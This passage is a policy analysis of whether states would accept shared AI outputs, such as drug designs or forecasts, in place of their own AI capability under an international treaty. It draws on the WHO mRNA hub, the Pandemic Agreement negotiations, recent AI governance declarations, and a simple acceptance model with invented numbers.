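In June 2021 the WHO announced a centre in South Africa that would learn to make mRNA vaccines and then teach manufacturers elsewhere. These vaccines contain messenger RNA with instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. The WHO asked the companies already making mRNA vaccines for help, but they declined.

Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, therefore set out to copy Moderna's vaccine. It chose Moderna's because more had been published about it than about Pfizer's, and because Moderna had promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic. Scientists at Stanford University had already read the vaccine's genetic sequence from drops left in used vials and posted it online. A team at the University of the Witwatersrand made DNA with that sequence and used enzymes to copy it into mRNA. Afrigen then enclosed the mRNA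 in tiny fat particles, which protect it and carry it into cells. Academic scientists abroad advised the project.

Afrigen announced its first batch in February 2022, less than eight months after the WHO announced the hub and about four months after laboratory work began. The Bucy panels had expected little from taking products apart, but taking apart the vaccine that Afrigen copied revealed its most important ingredient, and published research supplied much of the rest.

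However, the first batch was only a few drops. Producing millions of identical, sterile doses and testing them on people would take years, and by 2022 the world had more Covid-19 vaccine than it could use. The hub's sponsors had always hoped to use the method for other diseases, and this became the hub's main purpose. The WHO and its partner, the Medicines Patent Pool, chose manufacturers in 15 countries to learn the method: Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tunisia, Ukraine and Vietnam. In 2024 the Argentine company Sinergium took the lead on a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, which it planned to share with the other manufacturers.

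By the end of 2025, the programme had no vaccine on sale, and its candidates were still years from approval. In 2026 it is best seen as a research and training network that might supply vaccines in a later pandemic. It has given its members part of the capability to make vaccines, at a modest cost and without the original companies' consent, but too late to supply doses against Covid-19.

Another South African company, Aspen, had a working factory and a licence from Johnson & Johnson to sell its vaccine under Aspen's own brand, but it received no orders in 2022. A factory that relies on emergency orders needs other income between emergencies. Gavi has since set aside up to $1 billion of leftover COVAX money to support vaccine manufacturing in Africa.

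### Shares of output in the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members tried to write better rules in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. It would set up a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return they would get a share of the vaccines, treatments and tests that companies develop.

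Under the text reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), in a pandemic participating manufacturers must make about 20% of their production available to the WHO as the doses are made. They must donate at least 10% of their production, and the WHO can buy the rest of that 20% at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

Such a rule would have made a large difference in 2021 if every manufacturer had followed it. A fifth of the 9.72 billion doses used by December is about 1.9 billion, twice what COVAX delivered. A fifth of the 700 million doses in the first four months of vaccination would have been 140 million, compared with COVAX's 38 million by the end of March. But 1.9 billion doses would have fully vaccinated only about a quarter of the people in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The rule also binds only companies that join. And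 the agreement merely recognises that emergency trade restrictions should be proportionate and temporary, so a government could still block all of a factory's exports.

Poorer countries wanted technology as well as doses. The African states and the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 mostly developing countries that includes Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, pressed for firm duties to share it. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, countries with large drug industries insisted that transfers remain voluntary. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that this was the last point in dispute. The drug-producing countries largely won. Governments must promote transfers of technology "as mutually agreed", including to hubs that the WHO coordinates, but no company has to share its technology. Contracts under PABS must also include options for licensing manufacturers in developing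 countries.

None of this is in force. The agreement opens for signature only once members adopt an annex with the detailed rules for PABS, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. In May 2026 the members gave themselves another year to finish the annex. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the ninth round of talks ended in November with clear progress on access and benefits but no agreement. Three more rounds are due between January and March, and the annex should be ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

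The main dispute is about when a company or laboratory has to take on binding duties. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models. The Africa Group wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and raw data, and users to accept binding duties before they get access. The European Union prefers to build on existing laboratories and open databases, with different terms for different users. It fears that requiring contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow science and drive companies to get their data elsewhere.

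In *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Cullinan (2026) says the EU opposes standard contracts altogether. This seems too strong, since Buder finds binding contracts in both models and the agreement requires them for manufacturers. The developing countries' distrust is easy to understand after COVAX. Speaking for the Group for Equity, Indonesia told the November talks that countries don't want to rely on charity in the next pandemic (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

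James Love of Knowledge Ecology International doubts that pathogen samples and sequences give poorer countries much bargaining power. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that a company can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that nobody can reliably trace which sequence it used. He would impose the duty to share when governments approve and buy the finished product. In November, Pakistan replied to a similar argument that finding data somewhere is not the same as having prompt and lawful access to it. That is true, but a company in a hurry might settle for the data it can find.

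### A design for everyone and doses for a few

A sole AI developer could avoid one of COVAX's problems, because a file, unlike vaccine doses, can be copied for everyone. If an international laboratory had designed Moderna's vaccine, it could have sent the sequence to every government the same day. Most governments would still have needed someone else to run the trials and make the vaccine, so they would have waited in the same queue for doses.

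The laboratory could do more than Moderna did. The countries that supported the waiver wanted the technology to *make* vaccines, and nearly all of it could be shared without sharing the AI that designed them, because production instructions are themselves an output. The laboratory would have no shareholders who profit from keeping the instructions secret. Teaching people to run an mRNA factory is also much less dangerous than teaching them to enrich uranium, because the factory handles no live virus. The laboratory could publish the whole process, from the list of ingredients to the tests for each batch, and send people to train the staff. Output-only sharing could then satisfy much of the demand that the drug companies refused in 2021.

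However, instructions don't create factories or raw materials. In the first year of a pandemic, most doses would probably come from a few countries, whose governments could ban exports. An AI treaty that promised medicines would therefore need money to place orders on the first day and factories in several regions that have regular work between emergencies. Love's suggestion would also suit AI outputs, because it is hard to prove that a company used a file that anyone can download. Before approving the sale of a medicine that the laboratory designed, member governments could require every manufacturer to reserve a share for poorer members.

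### Whether prompt delivery would have been enough

Late doses can't fully explain the demand for technology, since India and South Africa made their request months before COVAX missed its first target. They already had reason to doubt that poorer countries would get the vaccines they needed. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in the 2009 flu pandemic, and patented HIV drugs had for years been too expensive for most African patients, many of whom died. India also had a large drug industry that could profit from a waiver.

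But prompt delivery would probably have kept many other countries from backing the waiver. Support for it grew while COVAX was falling behind, and Aspen received no orders once doses were plentiful, which suggests that few governments would pay to have an African source. For a country without a drug industry, local production was mainly insurance against being last in the queue again, and it would have seemed less necessary if doses had arrived on time.

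Countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa would probably have wanted the technology even without the 2021 vaccine shortage, for their industries and their independence. They kept asking for it in the Pandemic Agreement negotiations long after the shortage had ended. The shortage has made their case more persuasive to others, and a supplier that fails once may have to offer far more the next time. If the sole developer's first promised medicine reached poor members two years after rich ones, later deliveries would have to be very good to win back their trust.

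## When a state would accept outputs in place of capability

Some governments would probably have been content with vaccines that arrived on time, while others wanted the technology regardless. States would probably divide the same way over AI outputs. Whether a state accepted them would depend on what it wanted from AI and what it could get without the treaty.

### Which motives outputs can serve

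Dennis and colleagues find three kinds of motive behind calls to share AI's benefits. The first is to improve growth and welfare, mainly in poorer countries. The second is to support technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, such as a leading state's wish to win partners or persuade others to accept safety rules.

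Outputs serve welfare best. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and cheap medicines and reliable rain forecasts would help many of them. But much of the growth from AI might come from its doing everyday work, such as keeping accounts or writing software, and shared results can't do that work. Dennis and colleagues also worry that automation could erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive industries. Output-only sharing would postpone this problem if nobody deployed the sole developer's general systems, but if only the host state deployed them, poorer countries would face the competition without having the systems themselves.

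Self-determination is harder to satisfy. A state can adopt a finished drug and regulate it much like any other, since its medicines agency doesn't need to know how the molecule was designed. But the state can't develop the next drug itself, and it has no say in which disease that drug will treat.

Outputs can be an incentive for states to join, and sharing some of them also protects the giver. The United States shares space surveillance data with other governments, including China, to prevent satellites from colliding. China gets the data without the American sensors. Sharing repairs to widely used software would work similarly. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of competition in which sharing AI technology narrows the leader's advantage and so tempts a follower to race. Sharing most outputs avoids this problem, but does little for a state that wants AI for its army or its influence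 abroad.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of offer the United States could make to other countries in return for cooperation on AI. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient something of value without much changing the balance of power between the two sides. Power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance, for example by giving it the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology or a veto over the most important decisions about developing and using AI. The boundary is blurred, since a very large investment that the giver can't take back also gives the recipient some power.

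Justen thinks that a state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may need a share of power. If China stopped its programme in return for benefits, it might fear that the United States would later break its promises, keep sole control of a very powerful technology and leave China with little. In a tense period, China might even attack American data centres to prevent this. More medicines would not remove that fear, because China would be worried about what the Americans could do with the model.

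Nearly all the outputs in a peaceful programme are what Justen calls benefits. Justen doesn't test the argument on past agreements, but it is consistent with some states building their own navigation satellites even though GPS was free.

### What governments asked for in 2025 and 2026

Governments have described what they want from AI in several recent texts. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, they adopted the New Delhi Declaration, which Fortune (2026) describes as nonbinding. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as adopting it, including the United States and China, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, gave its position in May in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), and again in July in a second statement (G77, 2026) at the UN's first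 Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China had published its own programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), a year earlier.

| Text | Computing power | Models | Skills | Finished results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's action plan, July 2025 | Yes | Open-source platforms | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Only as "AI research infrastructure" | Open-source applications | Yes | No |
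| G77, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, foundation models | Yes | No |
| G77, July 2026 | Yes | Only as technology transfer | Yes | No |

All four texts call for skills, and three explicitly call for computing power. None calls for finished results such as drug designs or forecasts. The closest is a line in the New Delhi Declaration about helping individuals access knowledge, information and "cross-border AI solutions".

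Other statements from the period support the same conclusion. Cardoso (2025) reports that in July 2025 the BRICS group called for open-source AI and the global sharing of technology and knowledge. African leaders meeting in Kigali that April wanted a framework for open datasets and AI models, according to CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI*. They also planned a $60 billion fund, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*.

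In May the G77 said that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies", and in July it predicted that the next divide would be over "the capacity to shape technology". Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs saw agreement forming that countries need "capacity, not access alone". Sharing only outputs would offer these governments even less than access, which they already consider insufficient without capacity.

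This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody had offered these governments a steady supply of results, and diplomats don't usually ask for something they already get for free, such as protein structures. When the product was scarce, as vaccines were in the pandemic talks, many of the same governments demanded a share of it. These governments also ask for more than they expect to receive.

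Recent agreements suggest that governments that talk about independence will also work with a foreign supplier. In February 2026 the African Union (2026) announced an agreement with Google, an American company, to advance Africa's "sovereign AI". In July, 29 countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC, a regional communications body, says the organization's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services. But these suppliers offer technology that members can use for their own purposes, which a list of results would not provide.

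### The middle powers' case for their own models

The best-developed argument against relying on others comes from countries with strong AI researchers but too little money and computing power to compete alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. It argues that everyone else must either depend on American or Chinese AI, and risk having their data copied, their service cut off or the best abilities withheld, or avoid foreign AI and fall behind the countries that use it.

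Abecassis and colleagues compare four options. Imported closed models are good, but the supplier can restrict access to them. Open models are cheap but lag behind, and governments may stop their release once they become dangerous. National companies would duplicate each other's spending. Abecassis and colleagues favour the fourth option, a joint project, because training a model costs the same however many countries use it. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable.

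Several people behind the blueprint work at research institutes or companies that might gain from such a project. Their main evidence that it could compete on a smaller budget is the success of DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models they place below the frontier. Still, the talent exists, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

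How far the argument by Abecassis and colleagues applies to output-only sharing depends on who can use the sole developer's model. Published results create little dependency. But if the host state could use the model for its army and industry, every other member would be in the position Abecassis and colleagues call weakness.

Poorer countries may not need a frontier model. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that adapting open models to local languages, laws and farming brings most of the development benefit at a fraction of the cost. A treaty that left such models in use would then take little from these countries at first. But Stauffacher expects most nations to reject binding rules that seem to be "pulling up the ladder", and wants the same agreement to include real, funded access.

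### What states already have

Most countries already have access to strong models, so few would have nothing without a share of the outputs. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all available in 184 of the UN's 193 member states, apart from parts of Ukraine, according to Dennis and colleagues. China and Russia were among the nine exceptions. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) points out that many countries can also choose between closed American systems and downloadable Chinese models.

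A ban on further development would probably leave today's models in use, as the MIRI draft does, but customers would not get the better models that companies would have sold them later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth $10 billion a year to a country now and that without a treaty its value would rise by $4 billion each year. The treaty freezes that value at $10 billion and adds outputs worth $15 billion a year. The country is better off for three years and worse off from the fourth, when the missed improvements are worth $16 billion a year. If the treaty also withdrew existing models, the country would be worse off sooner.

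A country should therefore value the outputs it receives by what they add, minus the value of any AI access it loses. For the most sensitive abilities, it may have little access to lose, since companies already restrict them, as EU officials found when they tried to get access to Mythos.

A country without an AI industry might oppose such a treaty in the negotiations and then sign it anyway, because once the states that host the AI companies had joined, staying out would not restore its access to the better models.

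### A simple condition for accepting

A state that compares the treaty with building its own AI should accept if

q·b > p·v − c.

Here b is the value of the outputs, minus the value of any lost access, and q is the chance that the state keeps receiving them. The chance that the state's own programme succeeds is p, the value of success, including security, is v, and the cost of trying, including sanctions and other penalties, is c. The numbers below are invented, with values and costs in billions of dollars over the life of the treaty.

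| State | q | b | q·b | p | v | c | p·v − c | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 50 | 3 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Middle power alone | 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 0.05 | 300 | 40 | −25 | Yes |
| Middle power in a joint project | 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 0.4 | 300 | 25 | 95 | No |
| Large state | 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | No |

The small state would lose money on its own programme, so it would accept outputs instead, even if they were worthless. Most countries are probably in this position. More than 150 have no AI computing hub, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). Offering them outputs might still secure their help with enforcement, such as reporting chip smugglers.

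The middle power accepts outputs in place of capability if it would have to develop that capability alone. It refuses if it can join other states, because a joint project is more likely to succeed and each state pays less of the cost. A treaty would therefore be easier to agree before such projects exist.

The offer is worth 230 less to the large state than its own programme. Guaranteeing the supply of outputs would add only 30 to the offer's value. Better enforcement would do more. If chip controls cut the state's chance of success from 50% to 25%, its own programme would be worth only 50 and it would accept the offer. It would also accept if the value of success fell from 1,000 to 500, which could happen if its rivals gave up their programmes too and it no longer needed AI to defend itself. These results depend on the numbers, but any state that values success far more than outputs will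 respond more to changes in its prospects than to extra outputs.

The condition also assumes that states that refuse to join get no outputs, but anyone can download a standing release. If a state receives the same results whether or not it joins, only the penalties give it a reason to join. To give it another reason, the developer would have to reserve something for members, but files held by 100 governments would probably leak before long.

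### The value of lower shared risk

Most importantly, the condition omits that a state may want the ban for its own safety. Suppose the large state counts a global AI catastrophe as a loss of 10,000, and its refusal would wreck the treaty and raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5%. Joining is then worth another 400, so the state should accept even without outputs. If it thinks its refusal would add only one percentage point, joining is worth another 100, and the total of 170 is still less than 300. A state's decision may therefore depend more on how dangerous its government believes AI to be than on what the laboratory produces.

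The largest powers appear to share some of these fears. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds the same four concerns in many countries' policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous systems. The article promotes a report that calls for a global compact, so it may overstate the agreement. Most of the measures it describes require companies to test models or report incidents, which is a much smaller step than giving up a national programme.

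A small state benefits from lower risk, but this gives it little reason to comply, because it gets that benefit when the large states stop, whether or not it complies.

The condition also assumes that a government acts as a single decision-maker that carefully weighs gains and losses. It leaves out prestige and the companies that would lobby against a ban, and it treats the chance of success as fixed, although cheaper methods would raise it over time. A state might also sign the treaty and continue developing AI in secret.

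### Letting members choose the research

A sole developer could make its outputs more valuable by letting members decide what it works on. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make new hypotheses very easy to produce, so that science is limited by the money, equipment and patients needed to test them. They note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. If they are right, letting members vote on which of the model's answers get tested would matter more than letting them choose its questions.

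Majority voting would serve some members badly, because a disease found in 20 of 100 member states could lose every vote. The developer could instead give each member a share of the budget, much as international telescopes often divide observing time among the countries that pay for them. If each of 100 members controlled $9 million a year for drug trials, 25 of them would have to combine a year's shares to pay for one large phase 3 trial, which might cost $225 million in today's money. Combining shares this way seems feasible for a disease such as malaria.

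Members would then have some of the control the G77 asks for. They would still learn little about building AI, and the developer would presumably refuse military questions. The change would therefore appeal mostly to countries with little prospect of building their own AI, and would do much less to persuade a large state. But if those countries felt they owned part of the programme, they might enforce the ban more willingly.

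### When answers on request become access

Answers on request would add more value, since members could ask about their own crops, viruses and factories. If each of 100 members sent ten requests a year and each request took one staff member a week, about 25 people could do the work. This would still be output sharing, because the laboratory would decide on each answer separately.

Now suppose a chemist wants to test 300 variants of a molecule, and the staff approve the project rather than each question. The model scores each variant within minutes, and the chemist uses each score to decide what to try next. The member then has access to the model, even if it answers questions about only one protein. The number of questions matters less than whether the user can choose each one based on the last answer without asking permission again.

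According to Justen, a supplier can limit access by offering a narrow or older model, filtering its answers, slowing it down, monitoring its use or cutting it off. A model with all these limits would be hard to distinguish from an automated request service. An "outputs only" treaty could gradually come to provide access through many small conveniences, so it should specify in advance which fields allow project approvals and how many questions a project includes.

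An industrial country would value this kind of access much more than a standing release, but the supplier can end it at any time. Justen points out that a promise of something revocable needs more credibility. For the large state in the table, doubling the value of the outputs to 200 would raise q·b to 140 if q stayed at 0.7, but only to 100 if the state's confidence in the supply fell to 0.5. Even 140 is less than half of what the state would need.

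### Adding money or votes

Money is the most flexible addition, since a poor country can spend it on the clinics and factories that outputs require. Winning over a large state this way would be expensive, since the one in the example would need another 230. Justen warns that states may speed up their AI programmes if they expect to be paid for slowing them down, and a group of middle powers could start a joint project partly to get a better offer.

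Escrow could make the promise more believable. Each side would deposit money with a third party and lose it if it broke the agreement. Holding medicines in escrow would be cruel, because patients would have to wait for treatments that already existed. Justen also suggests proceeding in reversible steps. China, for example, could at first halt its programme without dismantling it. This would protect China if the United States broke its word, but it would leave the United States less secure because China could restart the programme quickly.

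Votes could change a large state's decision where more outputs would not, because they address its fear that someone else will control the model. In the example, a veto over any military use might lower the value of an independent programme from 1,000 to 500 and make the supply of outputs 90% certain. The expected value of the offer would then be 90, against 50 for the independent programme. Justen would call such a veto power-sharing, so the arrangement would no longer be output-only.

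An ordinary seat would do much less, because in Forethought's plan the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could outvote all the other members together. Giving every member a veto would give each too much power, since one government could then stop the release of a malaria drug. Instead, a few large states could hold vetoes over military use and changes to the treaty, while a majority decided everything else.

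Even a veto protects members only as far as they can enforce it. Justen expects that very advanced AI could let whoever controls it break almost any agreement with few consequences, and has no solution. Members would need some physical control over the laboratory as well, for example by requiring staff from several states to approve each use of the model before the computers will run it. The host state could still send soldiers into the building, so members would also need a way to shut the computers down from outside.
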